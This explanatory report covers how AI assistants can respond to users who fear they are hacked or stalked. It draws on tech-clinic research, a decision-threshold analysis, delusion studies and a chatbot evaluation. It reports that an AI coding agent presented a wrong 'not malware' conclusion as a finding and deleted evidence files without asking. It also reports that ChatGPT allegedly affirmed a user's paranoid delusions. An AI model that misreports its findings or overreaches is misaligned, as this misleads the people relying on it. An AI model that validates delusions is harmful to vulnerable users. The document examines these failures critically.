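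### When the assistant can inspect the machine

An assistant that can run commands on a computer can find evidence that the user couldn't describe. A published transcript from 24 March 2026 shows how this can help and how it can go wrong. That morning, attackers uploaded a poisoned version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python code. LiteLLM is a popular package for connecting software to language models. Minutes later, a code editor automatically downloaded the poisoned version to the laptop of an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the engineer as Callum McMahon.

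The laptop froze with 11,000 processes running, and McMahon forced it to restart. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows what happened when McMahon asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. Claude examined the logs and running processes and concluded that the strange commands were "not malware" and that one of its own sessions had probably got stuck in a loop.

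This was a reasonable first guess, because software bugs are far more common than brand-new malware, but Claude was wrong to treat it as a finding. Claude had relied on records of a different shutdown, about nine and a half hours earlier. It also found nothing suspicious running after the restart, but the restart had stopped whatever was running before. When McMahon supplied the first few characters of the hidden code, Claude took them as confirmation, although a malicious program could just as easily have begun with the same characters.

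McMahon doubted the explanation and told Claude to keep looking. Claude then blamed an update to the code editor. A search of the installed packages finally turned up a malicious file that ran every time Python started. Finding it had taken 27 minutes. Claude worked out that the file collected passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and tried to send them to the attackers. It listed what they might have taken and advised replacing all of it without waiting for proof that the data had reached them. It also checked the company's servers, found no sign of spread, and suggested whom to warn. PyPI quarantined the package two hours and 32 minutes after its upload (PyPI, 2026).

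The clean-up was less careful. When McMahon asked Claude to confirm the find, it replied that both copies of the file "are now deleted". The contents survived elsewhere here, but an agent should save evidence and ask before it deletes anything. McMahon later triggered the malicious package again by reopening the code editor, because removing the files had not closed the route by which they arrived.

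In a second account, FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, McMahon advises people to "maybe ask it twice" when Claude reports that everything is fine. A non-expert might not know to do that, so the assistant should state which records it examined, which period they cover and what it could not see. Claude could accurately have told McMahon, "I found no malware running now, but the restart would have stopped it," which would have explained why the search should continue.

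### When to hand over

Some cases need a person or an organisation that can do what the assistant can't.

- **A domestic violence hotline or advocate** can help when the suspect is a partner or relative, preferably before the user changes anything.
- **A tech clinic** suits cases with many devices, access that keeps returning or signs that nobody can explain. The New York clinic takes clients through referrals, so an advocate may be the way in.
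- **A spyware helpline**, such as the one that the digital rights group Access Now runs for activists and journalists, is the right contact after a genuine Apple threat notification. The user should ask before resetting the phone, which could destroy the evidence.
- **The bank** should hear immediately about missing money, exposed card details or a stranger who has controlled a computer used for banking. The user should call the number on the card, never one from a pop-up.
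- **The police** can deal with threats, stalking and extortion. If the user has found a tracker, Google notes that officers may ask for the device or its identifier.
- **An employer's security team** should hear about any work device or work account, because other people's data may be at risk.

A link alone is often a poor referral. Srirag, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, used automated classifiers to sort 52,605 pages from Australian institutions. Fewer than 1% covered privacy violations, the category that includes covert surveillance, and many pages required late secondary or early university reading skills. The assistant can help more by explaining what the service does and drafting two or three sentences for the user to read out.

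### One case from first message to advice

For the user whose phone keeps getting hot and whose ex knew where she was on Saturday, the assistant's first reply can explain that heat alone is weak evidence of hacking, that her ex may well have some way of learning her location, and that several of the possible ways don't involve hacking her phone. The reply should also ask whether she feels safe now and whether he has ever handled or set up the device she is typing on.

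In this invented case, she replies that she is safe. He bought the iPhone and knew the passcode until she changed it in June, when he moved out. She can borrow her sister's laptop, so the assistant suggests continuing on it without signing in to her usual account. It then asks what he knew and when the phone began heating up.

He texted to ask whether she had enjoyed the garden centre, a trip she had told nobody about. A fortnight earlier, he knew about a train journey to York. He has never referred to her messages or calls. Her device started running hot on Thursday, the morning after an update, and the heat is already fading.

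The assistant can now set the heat aside. He is unlikely to have guessed correctly about two unannounced trips, and a tracker in her car would not have recorded her train journey. The remaining possibilities are location sharing, access to her Apple Account, a tracker in her bag and software on the phone. Stalkerware is possible because he once had the passcode, but the only thing he has shown he knows is her location.

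She opens the phone's settings, taps her name and reads out the list of devices. It includes an iPad that their son keeps at his father's house. Nobody appears in the list of people who can see her location, but the iPad can still show her phone's position. It is signed in as her, so it wouldn't be listed as another person. She also empties her bag and finds no tracker.

The assistant can tell her, "I can't rule out spyware, but the iPad is a more likely explanation. It may be showing your ex where your phone is." It should add that this doesn't prove he has used it. Before she removes the iPad from her account, she can photograph the list with her sister's phone and think about how he will react when the map stops working. The assistant gives her a hotline number for help with that decision. Emergency Reset would be excessive because it would also stop her sharing things like photos and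 calendars with other people.

If she decides to go ahead, she removes the iPad, changes the account password and checks which phone numbers can receive its security codes. Her son may need an account of his own. If her ex still knows about trips she makes after these changes, he has another source of information, and she should take the notes and photographs to an advocate who can refer her to a clinic.

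## What do false reassurance and false alarm each cost?

Either false reassurance or a false alarm could have left the woman whose ex knew about the garden centre open to tracking. If an assistant had only explained why her phone was hot, her ex could still have followed her through the iPad. If it had diagnosed stalkerware, she might have wiped the phone and signed back in to the same Apple Account, and the iPad would still have shown where she was. The false alarm about the phone would then also have falsely reassured her about the account.

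### Access that continues

The most obvious harm of false reassurance is that the intrusion continues. Big Issue's *Technology is creating new ways for domestic abusers to track victims* describes a woman named Mina who fled to emergency accommodation and thought she was safe. She had left behind a smartwatch linked to her phone through the cloud. Her abuser logged in, and within days he turned up at her refuge.

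An assistant that treated a clean malware scan as proof of safety would have confirmed the refuge resident's mistaken belief that she was safe. It could also have endangered the other residents by leaving the refuge's address exposed, which refuges usually keep secret.

Zou and colleagues describe a support agent who reassured the customer with the restraining order, whose ex-husband kept getting her passwords. She said that she had already spent a lot of money, that nobody had been able to fix the problem, and that it had almost driven her to suicide. The agent told her not to worry about her devices as long as she had the company's product installed. But antivirus software can't stop someone who guesses a password or controls the recovery address. An attorney in the study thought the agent was trying to make her feel better, as support agents normally do, but should have been honest about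 what the product couldn't do.

Delay can also cost money, particularly if the intruder can get into a bank account or the email account used to reset its password. There is little evidence on how much. *Shortchanged* (2024), an analysis of consumer complaints about financial abuse by partners, includes ten people who had paid a total of $41,970 in indirect costs such as legal fees, overdraft fees and digital forensics. That is an average of about $4,200 each, on top of anything the abuser took, but it doesn't show how much an earlier warning would have saved.

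### Evidence that disappears

A person who believes nothing is wrong has no reason to save evidence. For *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025) spoke to 19 people who help abuse survivors with legal cases, including advocates, attorneys, a judge and a police officer. One described a client who suspected an ex had compromised a computer. By the time the client sought help, they believed the ex had erased the traces. Another client's partner had spied on her with cameras in their home, but she had been out of the home for about a year and had only her own testimony to offer.

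Some services delete their logs after a short time, so an assistant that wrongly reassures someone in March may leave her with no sign-in history in June. Missing evidence is hard to get later. Wisconsin courts normally hold restraining order hearings about two weeks after the request, and a worker at a restraining order clinic said this leaves no time to demand records from a technology company. One study participant had never seen a client with documents proving that someone had taken over an account.

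False alarms can also lead people to reset their devices, which destroys evidence. Tseng and colleagues report that consultants at the New York clinic sometimes had to tell clients that a reset had probably erased any traces of an intrusion. WomensLaw suggests keeping a log of incidents, which can reveal patterns and may help in a legal case. A log is useful whichever explanation is right, as long as the suspected person can't read it.

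### People who stop asking

An assistant may be talking to someone the police have already dismissed. British watchdogs reviewed 470 cases of stalking and breaches of protective orders, and The Independent reports that police had "overtly minimalised or trivialised" the behaviour in 46 of them, about one in ten. That count may leave out cases in which officers were polite but did little. *Changes needed to ensure stalking victims get the right response from police* (2024), a statement from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, says that police understanding of stalking is improving but that too often they still don't take these cases seriously enough.

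Victims of account compromise can sound paranoid even when they describe it accurately. A respondent to research by the British charity Changing Lives wrote that "you seem crazy" when you explain that someone with access to your email account can monitor the web pages you visit and your location. This is possible with some accounts, since a single Google sign-in can cover email, browsing history and location. The officers she met judged her claim by how it sounded, and an assistant that did the same would repeat their mistake.

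Courts can be dismissive even when they accept the facts. One participant interviewed by Stephenson and colleagues had seen court officials believe that an ex was using a client's accounts without consent, then play it down as the kind of thing couples share. In another case, an abuser produced an edited version of a text conversation. The judge couldn't tell which version was real and denied the restraining order. These recollections come from people who chose to take part, so they don't show how common such rulings are. The participants also remembered judges who bent the rules in a survivor's favour.

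Some people give up when their reports are dismissed, and others never ask for help. Changing Lives found that fear, shame or a lack of trust kept some victims from reporting. A survivor quoted by Worldcrunch had to file an official complaint because the police did not take online stalking seriously at first, and many people would not have persisted.

The Mayor of London cites research on people referred to the domestic abuse charity Refuge for help with technology. Only about 5% of those most affected had previously sought support for abuse involving technology, and over 90% did not know what support they needed. A chatbot could easily be the first place they ask. No study here followed users whose concerns a chatbot had dismissed, but someone who hears "it's probably nothing" from an officer and then from an assistant may well not ask again.

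### What a false alarm costs

Researchers have documented false alarms less thoroughly than false reassurance, partly because they have mostly studied people who sought help. Someone who wiped a phone that was never hacked has no reason to visit a tech clinic. Still, it is fairly clear how false alarms cause harm.

A factory reset deletes any photos, notes and messages the owner has not copied elsewhere. It can also delete the app that generates the owner's sign-in codes, and without backup codes the owner may be locked out of some accounts. People who distrust the phone itself may pay for a new one, as the customer with the restraining order kept doing without success.

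Frightened people are also good targets for fraudsters. Fake recovery services promise to remove a hacker or win back an account for a fee, and some ask for a password or remote control of the computer. A user whose device was clean can end up paying a scammer and giving them access to an account or the computer.

Telling someone they have been hacked also makes them wonder who did it, and they may blame a partner, a flatmate or the nephew who set up the laptop. The director who told Zou and colleagues that support agents should stay neutral pointed out that the accused person has rights too, which is a good reason not to name a culprit.

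A hot phone is no basis for accusing anyone, since even strong physical evidence can leave a person's intention in doubt. The Wisconsin judge described a case in which someone found an AirTag in the boot of their car and insisted that the other parent had put it there to track the car. The other parent said the tag had been in their child's backpack and must have fallen out.

A wrong accusation can hurt a genuine victim as well. Participants in the Wisconsin study said cases often depend on whether the judge finds the survivor credible. Suppose an assistant tells a woman that her ex installed spyware, she repeats this in court, and an examiner finds none. Her ex can then use the mistake to cast doubt on the rest of her testimony, including her account of threats he really did send.

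A false alarm can also add to a person's fear. Several clients asked the New York clinic to check brand-new phones that, as far as they knew, their abuser had never touched, because the phones had dropped some calls. When a consultant's email arrived at an odd hour with an unfamiliar greeting, one client worried that someone might have taken over the consultant's account. Tseng and colleagues call this hypervigilance, a state of constant alertness that is common after trauma. These clients had good reasons to be afraid of someone, and a careless diagnosis would have given them another reason to fear every device they owned. If a person has a delusion of being watched, such a diagnosis could strengthen it.

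Fear of using a phone can also cut someone off from help. Clients often didn't answer when the clinic called from a private number, which is understandable if an abuser has harassed them by phone. Others changed their numbers or email addresses, so consultants had trouble staying in touch. Of the 62 clients in the study, 18 said on their referral forms that only their phone or only their email was safe to use, and two said neither was. If one of those 18 stops using her only safe means of contact because of a false alarm, her caseworker may have no way to reach her.

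### One probability, several decisions

A user who asks "Am I hacked?" is asking for one verdict but has several decisions to make: whether to look at a list of sign-ins, whether to reset the phone, and whether to say anything to the person they suspect. An unnecessary look at the sign-ins wastes a few minutes, but voicing a mistaken suspicion could end a marriage.

A simple rule from decision theory deals with each step separately. Let p be the probability of a compromise that the step would help with. Let C be the cost of taking the step if there is no such compromise, and B the net benefit if there is one, after subtracting the trouble the step causes. The step is worth taking when its expected benefit is larger than its expected cost:

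p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives a threshold. The step is worth taking when p is greater than C/(C + B).

The table uses invented values for someone who has no reason to fear a violent reaction. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of C to B matters.

| Step | C | B | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sign-in list | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Factory reset, after copying photos and saving backup codes | 5 | 50 | 9% |
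| Factory reset with nothing saved | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Accusing a relative | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of a compromise that either a check or a reset would deal with. The expected value of checking who is signed in is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1, or about +4. For a reset with nothing saved, it is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 20, or −13. The check is therefore worth doing and the reset is not. An assistant that answers "yes, you've been hacked" encourages the reset, and one that answers "no" discourages the check. The better answer is "probably not, but it's worth checking who is signed in".

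Copying the photos first lowers the threshold for a reset from 29% to 9%. The chance of a compromise stays the same, but an unnecessary reset would do less harm.

On these values, almost anyone with a suspicion should look at their sign-in list. Checking breaks even at roughly a 2% chance of account compromise, which is the figure invented for people without an abusive ex. For someone who has left a controlling partner, the clinic's figure of 27% with an unexplained device on an account is far above that. The clinic's 7% for potential spyware is too low to justify a reset, even with everything saved.

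The same reasoning supports offering a helpline number without first verifying the abuse. If seeing the number does 0.1 units of harm to someone who doesn't need it and 50 units of good to someone who does, the offer is worth making when the chance that the person needs it is above 0.2%.

### Where the formula fails

A reset removes software from a phone, so p in the formula should be the probability that the phone has malicious software on it. If someone has a 60% chance of account compromise and a 5% chance of spyware, the 5% should be compared with the 29% threshold, and the formula doesn't support a reset.

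The calculation also requires numbers that nobody has. An assistant may only be able to say that the chance of spyware is between 1% and 10%. That is enough to reject a reset with nothing saved, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 29%. The threshold for a reset with everything saved is 9%, which falls inside the range, so the assistant should look for more evidence before choosing.

The user bears the consequences of false reassurance or a false alarm, and the assistant may not know how serious they would be. Resetting a device might be a nuisance for one person but erase another's only recordings of a parent who has died. Someone who can't afford a second phone loses more by discarding the first. The assistant can describe the consequences of each step, but the user has to say how much they matter.

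The most serious failure comes when B is negative. An abuser who notices a lost connection may become more dangerous, so a protective step can leave the victim worse off even if her suspicion was right. No probability of compromise can then justify the step, but applying the formula mechanically can give the wrong answer. With C = 20 and B = −30, the threshold is −200%, which every case appears to pass. This happens because the formula is derived by dividing by C + B, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. Anyone using the rule should therefore check the sign of B first.

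A small chance of violence can make B negative. Suppose changing a password is worth 50 if the abuser does nothing and −200 if he becomes violent. If the chance of violence is q, B is 50 − 250q, which falls below zero once q passes 20%. At 30%, B is −25. If an advocate first helps the victim move somewhere safe and the chance falls to 5%, B rises to 37.5 and the password change becomes worthwhile.

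These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why the step should wait for a safety plan. A director at one security company told Zou and colleagues that the customer first plans with a support organisation, then returns to the company for help removing the app.

### Can anyone weigh a life against an inconvenience?

Some people will object to the −200 because it puts violence on the same scale as lost photos, which implies that enough lost photos would outweigh a serious injury or a death. The losses also fall on different people, so sparing a thousand people a pointless reset does not help a woman whose abuser finds her. On this view, an assistant should avoid any answer that could lead to someone's death, however much inconvenience that causes.

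Tabassum and colleagues take a similar position when they grade advice. They label a whole answer damaging if it contains one recommendation that could increase danger or destroy evidence. An answer that tells someone to confront a stalker, for example, would be damaging even if the rest of it gave good advice about passwords.

But every response, including a refusal to answer, trades off these harms. If an assistant sent everyone with a hot phone to a tech clinic, people in danger would wait longer. The New York clinic's administrator said that when a consultant spends four months on one client, the clinic is "not helping another 10 people". A rule of always protecting life is meant to avoid weighing harms, but it doesn't help when both options put life at risk. Cutting off an abuser's access may provoke him, and leaving it in place may let him find his victim. Choosing between them requires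 judging how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

The rule also fails if life is given an enormous value. If B for a factory reset were 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 29% to 0.4%. An assistant would then tell nearly everyone whose phone runs hot to wipe it, including victims who need the evidence on the phone and victims whose abuser would notice the reset.

The objection is valid against adding everything into one total, because many small conveniences could then outweigh a danger to one person. The designer of a test that weights errors by the harm they cause faces the same problem. An assistant can avoid it by asking about danger before it considers convenience. If someone dangerous might notice a step, the user should talk to an advocate before taking it, however much time an immediate fix would save. If nobody would react, the choice is between leaving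 a possible intruder in place and losing some photos, and the threshold is a reasonable way to make it.

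## How should the assistant respond when a belief cannot be confirmed or is implausible?

Some users remain certain they have been hacked even after every check has found nothing. Suppose a woman sees no unknown devices on her account and her malware scan detects nothing, but she still writes, "He's still in my phone. I know he is."

At least four situations could lead someone to write that.

| Situation | How it could produce the message | What would help to identify it |
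|---|---|---|
| A real intrusion that the checks missed | He reads the phone while she sleeps, or uses an app the scanner doesn't recognise | He repeats something that existed only on the phone |
| Hypervigilance after real abuse | He used to monitor her, and a dropped call now feels like a warning | Her recent examples are all faults or coincidences |
| A mistaken technical theory | He follows her with a tracker in her car, and she blames the phone | He knows where she drives but nothing about her messages |
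| A delusion | She would hold the belief whatever the evidence | An assessment by a clinician |

These situations can overlap. A survivor who is alarmed by every dropped call may also have a tracker in her car. The assistant often can't tell which situation it is dealing with, so its reply should be safe in all four.

### How common are delusions about hacking?

Delusions about technology are common among people in treatment for psychosis. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, reviewed the records of 228 adults with psychotic disorders who attended a day programme in Los Angeles between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (52%) had ones that involved technology, though elsewhere the paper gives that number as 77, which would be 38%. The most common theme, which 40 patients described, was that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi.

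The odds that a patient had a technology delusion rose by about 15% (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%) with each later year of admission. The researchers point out that staff may have become more likely to ask about technology.

The patients' evidence resembled what people might report at a tech clinic. One noticed static on her phone and concluded that someone was listening. Another became suspicious when his router reset twice. A third believed that her mother was tapping or tracking her phone, which some parents do. The researchers worked from treatment notes and did not inspect devices, so the study can't show whether any of these patients were partly right.

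It also doesn't show that half the people who report hacking are delusional. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 10,000 adults have a psychotic disorder and that 500 of the others suspect hacking. If the 50 resemble the Los Angeles patients, about nine of them believe they have been hacked. Those nine are less than 2% of the 509 people who suspect hacking. But if each of the nine raises the suspicion with an assistant 20 times and the other 500 raise it once each, the nine account for about a quarter of the conversations.

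### Why an assistant can't diagnose a delusion

The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. An assistant rarely has much conflicting evidence to offer. A scan can miss stalkerware and can't detect a shared password, so someone who stays worried after a clean result may be reasoning correctly.

The assistant also cannot rely on how strange the story sounds. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, reviewed 43 sources dating back to 1810. They argue that plausibility has become a poor test because ordinary technology now allows monitoring that would have seemed bizarre a decade ago. They advise clinicians to give more weight to how firmly someone holds the belief, how much it preoccupies and distresses them,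 how it affects their daily life, and whether they have other symptoms of psychosis.

Those features are hard to judge from a chat. A woman whose ex really is stalking her may also be certain, preoccupied, distressed and afraid to leave the house. Three licensed mental health clinicians helped write Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions*, a study of sessions at tech clinics. They identified signs of stress in the transcripts but did not diagnose anyone, because a diagnosis requires direct contact with the person. An assistant usually has less information than the transcript of an hour-long appointment would provide.

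Abuse and delusion can also coexist. A woman might believe that her ex has put a chip in her head, while her ex's old tablet does still receive her messages. If an assistant treats everything she reports as a symptom, it will not discover that the tablet is receiving them.

### Chatbots that agree

According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that he had posted hours of videos of his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot tells him that he isn't mentally ill and affirms his suspicions that people are conspiring against him.

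They also report that ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the home was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him. They don't say whether this comes from the videos or from the lawsuit that his mother's estate filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT helped turn him against her and never suggested that he see a mental health professional. In the public chats, he and ChatGPT don't specifically discuss killing her or himself. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI has declined to give the estate the full chat history.

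The court decisions reported so far are procedural and don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. An order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the estate's suit with 11 others and paused them all until they had a trial judge. Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court, and a 2026 ruling described in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* lets that case continue alongside the state one. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

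OpenAI did not address the merits of the allegations. It said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise signs of mental or emotional distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people towards real-world support. It had also begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models. The estate alleges that OpenAI had earlier instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises.

Someone can ask calmly whether a printer is spying on him, so the assistant has to be accurate about the printer as well as recognise any distress. It could explain that a networked printer may light up because a computer has contacted it, and that the light is not evidence that his mother is watching him.

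Broader evidence on chatbots and delusions is still limited. Bokhari and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use AI intensively, to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner, and to report delusion-related content in their conversations. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether chatbots strengthened delusional beliefs or people who already held them turned to chatbots more often.

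The review also describes a distinction between a chatbot that worsens existing symptoms and one that becomes a "coauthor" of a harmful story. An assistant could become a coauthor by suggesting a new suspect or a more powerful kind of spyware. Even accurate information can have this effect. A list of ways to track someone may help a user whose ex keeps turning up, but it gives a user who has only heard static more things to fear. The assistant should therefore mention a surveillance method only when it could explain something the user has observed.

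The same restraint applies to accusations. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him. No finding supports that allegation yet.

### What tech clinics recommend

Consultants at tech clinics face the same problem with clients they can talk to. Ramjit and colleagues interviewed 11 of them, from clinics in New York, Seattle and Madison, Wisconsin. The researchers and clinicians then analysed 18 session transcripts, randomly sampled from 218 from the New York clinic.

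The consultants' training emphasised validation, which means affirming that a client's feelings and experiences are real and matter. Many clients had met only disbelief elsewhere, and the consultants thought listening to them relieved their anxiety. But they worried about validating fears that had no technical basis. One said that "if nothing is happening, it might make them more paranoid".

Long accounts of abuse could also use up the session and leave the client more upset. Some clients expected more than the clinic's tools could do and became angry or desperate when the checks found nothing. Others came back two or three months later with the same concerns, and the consultants did not know how to end the case.

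Two of the 18 transcripts showed severe difficulty telling reality from conspiracy or paranoia. The researchers marked hypervigilance and similar common reactions more than 80 times, and hallucinations, delusions and other signs of psychosis fewer than 25 times. The sample is small, and people who distrust technology may have been less willing to let the clinic record them.

The transcripts also showed that an ordinary question can sound like an accusation. One client avoided saying whether her abuser had ever handled her device, possibly because she feared that a "no" would end the conversation. The clinicians said that people whom institutions have repeatedly turned away may hear a diagnostic question as a test they have to pass. They advised consultants to explain why they are asking.

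Giving up a theory could also feel threatening to clients. Believing that an abuser can see everything keeps a person on guard, and abusers often encourage the belief by overstating their skills. If a consultant challenged the belief too hard, the client might stop listening.

The clinicians' main recommendation was to validate the experience but not the technical explanation. A consultant can acknowledge how hard it is to live without a phone, or how confusing security settings are, without agreeing that anyone has hacked the phone. The consultant can then offer another explanation, show the reasoning and suggest a way to test it later. If the client rejects that explanation, the consultant should know how to move on from the subject.

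Ramjit and colleagues also added three stages to the clinic's "understand, investigate, advise" procedure. The consultant now begins by explaining what the service may be unable to do, agrees on a plan before checking anything, and brings the consultation to a definite end. An assistant could adopt all three. However, these are experts' recommendations, and the study did not compare how clients fared with and without them.

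### Three replies to the same message

One of the study's examples is Casey, a composite client who says an ex hacks every new phone immediately. Casey has been avoiding phones and has read about powerful hacking tools. Someone in Casey's position might tell an assistant, "Every phone I buy is hacked at once."

A dismissive reply would be:

> "That isn't possible. Nobody can hack a brand-new phone that quickly, so you have nothing to worry about."

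Casey's ex probably isn't breaking into each new phone. But if Casey signs in to an account that the ex can also access, he may be able to see messages or location again within minutes. The reply rejects the theory, treats the whole problem as solved, and gives Casey no reason to mention the account.

An agreeing reply might be:

> "That's terrifying. He must have advanced spyware that infects each phone as soon as you turn it on. Stop using your phone and get a new number."

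This sounds more sympathetic, but it assumes the ex has an ability nobody has observed. It could also cut Casey off from a caseworker or friends.

A better reply would be:

> "It sounds exhausting to keep buying phones and still not feel able to use them. I can't tell yet whether anyone has got into them. Since the problem seems to follow you, I'd look at what the phones have in common. Did you sign in to the newest one with the same account as before? If so, anyone who had access to that account could still have it. What happened that made you think the phone was hacked?"

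In the first sentence, the assistant acknowledges something that is true whatever the cause. In the second, it admits that it is uncertain, so it won't have to retract a diagnosis later. The question about the account checks for a common route that the dismissive reply left out, and giving the reason for asking makes the question sound less like doubt. The last question is about what Casey observed, not the theory. If Casey may be typing on a phone that the ex can read, the assistant should raise that first.

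Suppose Casey answers that the new phone dropped two calls. The assistant can say that poor coverage is the usual cause and that dropped calls don't show that anyone is listening. If Casey disagrees, the assistant doesn't need to argue. It could reply, "We don't have to settle the calls now. Would you like to check the account anyway?"

### Reporting an inconclusive result

One of the study's model phrases for consultants to use after checking a client's account is "we can rule out account compromise here". Most checks that an assistant can guide don't support a claim that strong, because someone who uses the owner's unlocked phone may not show up in the account's device list.

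A more accurate summary would name the checks, their limits and the evidence that would matter next. For an Android user, it might read:

> "You checked which devices are signed in to your Google account and who can see your location, and you ran a Play Protect scan. None of these checks showed anyone else. That makes it less likely that he is using your Google account now, but it doesn't rule out an app that the scan missed or someone picking up your unlocked phone. I'd look again if an unfamiliar device appears on the list, or if he repeats something you wrote only on this phone. A hot phone or a dropped call alone wouldn't change my assessment."

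The last two sentences do the most to keep the conversation from repeating itself. If the assistant says beforehand what would count as evidence, it can respond consistently when the user returns with a new worry. It must also be willing to change its mind. If the ex does quote an unsent note, the assistant should say that this is important new evidence instead of repeating that the scan was clean.

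Bokhari and colleagues describe a patient with a delusion about the internet who went online with a clinician to test what the belief predicted. The results counted against the belief. An assistant is not providing therapy, but it can agree on a simple test with the user, such as checking the sign-in list again in a week. If the user suspects an ex of reading their phone, the assistant should not suggest leaving a false plan on it to see whether he reacts. If he is reading it, the plan could provoke him.

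### When to stop checking

A frightened person can always find something else to check. Bokhari and colleagues list checking and seeking reassurance among the things that can keep these delusions going, and an assistant is available for both at any hour. The clinicians in the tech clinic study warned that someone who fundamentally mistrusts technology could keep having appointments indefinitely, which makes an abrupt cut-off more likely.

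They suggested continuing only while the consultant has "traction", meaning that the consultant is making progress in diagnosing a technical problem or can identify a finite set of tasks the clinic can do. It is reasonable to stop if the consultant can't understand the concerns or if the concerns keep changing too quickly to investigate. The test doesn't depend on whether the story is plausible.

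Someone who believes a satellite is following her may ask who can see her phone's location. The assistant should help her find out, because that is a task that can be finished. Another user may have a plausible fear of spyware but want to run a sixth scan today after five found nothing. The assistant should explain why another scan won't help.

It could say:

> "We've checked your accounts, your location sharing and your apps, and I don't think we'd learn anything new by repeating those checks tonight. I can't explain the noises you heard. If you see a sign-in you don't recognise, we can look at that. You also said you've barely slept this week, and you deserve help with that whatever the cause is. Is there someone you trust who could stay with you, or a doctor you could call?"

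The suggestion to see a doctor is based on the lost sleep the user mentioned, not on a judgement about the belief. The clinicians cautioned that recommending therapy unasked can be inappropriate or offensive. At the New York clinic, a consultant can instead pass such concerns to the caseworker who referred the client. An assistant's user may have no caseworker, so the assistant has to raise the subject itself. It should also end the checking but continue the conversation.

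If the user talks about suicide or about attacking the person they suspect, the assistant should set aside the technical question and direct the user to emergency or crisis services, because the danger is the same whether or not the hacking is real.

### Could this caution lead to disbelief?

An assistant that watches for delusions may see them in genuine victims, whom police officers or judges may already have dismissed. The consultants whom Ramjit and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to discuss serious mental health problems at all because they didn't want to add to the dismissal that survivors already face. They also knew they lacked the tools to distinguish a mental health crisis from a rare, sophisticated attack. One would not call a client's theory impossible, "because I don't know if it's possible".

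Consultants who follow the clinicians' recommendations mostly don't need to decide whether a client is delusional. They can take the client's fear seriously, check what can be checked and stop when the tasks run out. They run the same checks for someone with an odd theory as for someone with an ordinary one.

The traction test works well for deciding what help to offer, but it can miss a real victim. If her attacker used something the checks can't detect, she too will run out of tasks and still be afraid. Before the assistant stops, it should ask whether anything specific justifies a more thorough examination, such as a genuine Apple threat notification or private information that could only have come from the device.

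The most useful question to ask the woman who wrote "He's still in my phone" may be what he has said or done that made her sure. If he quoted a note she never sent or synced, she needs a tech clinic to examine the phone, even though the scan was clean.

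## How well do AI assistants handle these questions now?

Recent AI assistants usually give sound general advice about hacked accounts and devices, but they often leave out warnings that someone with an abusive partner needs. No one yet knows how often they correctly judge whether a person has been hacked, because researchers have so far tested their advice rather than their diagnoses.

The most detailed test on abuse is *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, by researchers at New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Experts rated four chatbots' answers to questions about abusive partners, and survivors of such abuse gave their opinions of the answers.

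### How the abuse study worked

The researchers drew 431 questions from academic papers on abuse. Some were survivors' own words, and the researchers wrote others from descriptions of abuse. They then added 340 similar questions from Reddit and 412 from Quora.

Of these 1,183 questions, 385 involved a partner, concerned abuse through technology and asked for technical help. The researchers chose 193 of them to cover 17 types of abuse, such as locking someone out of an account, and 28 means of committing it, such as spyware or a shared phone plan. They flagged 54 of the 193 as possibly coming from abusers, which left 139 from apparent victims. Because this sample overrepresents rare kinds of abuse, its error rates are not those a typical survivor would encounter.

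Two of the chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are general-purpose models. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, are services for people experiencing partner abuse. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, runs on Claude, and Aimee runs on GPT.

The researchers instructed GPT-4o and Claude to act as a technology expert and advocate who puts victims' safety first, because answers to simpler prompts had often neglected safety. A survivor who asks a question without such instructions might therefore get a worse answer than those in the study.

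Ruth and Aimee sometimes asked questions before answering, so to get an immediate answer the researchers told both services that the user was safe and that the advice would not put her at risk. This made the four systems easier to compare, but it may also have made these two less likely to give the warnings that the experts were looking for.

The experts rated each answer's accuracy and completeness as complete, partial or minimal, and its safety as safe or not safe. They checked each answer against about three trusted sources, such as the National Network to End Domestic Violence or, for a question about a phone plan, the phone company.

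Two experts rated the same 30 answers to see how well they agreed, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety, which is substantial agreement.

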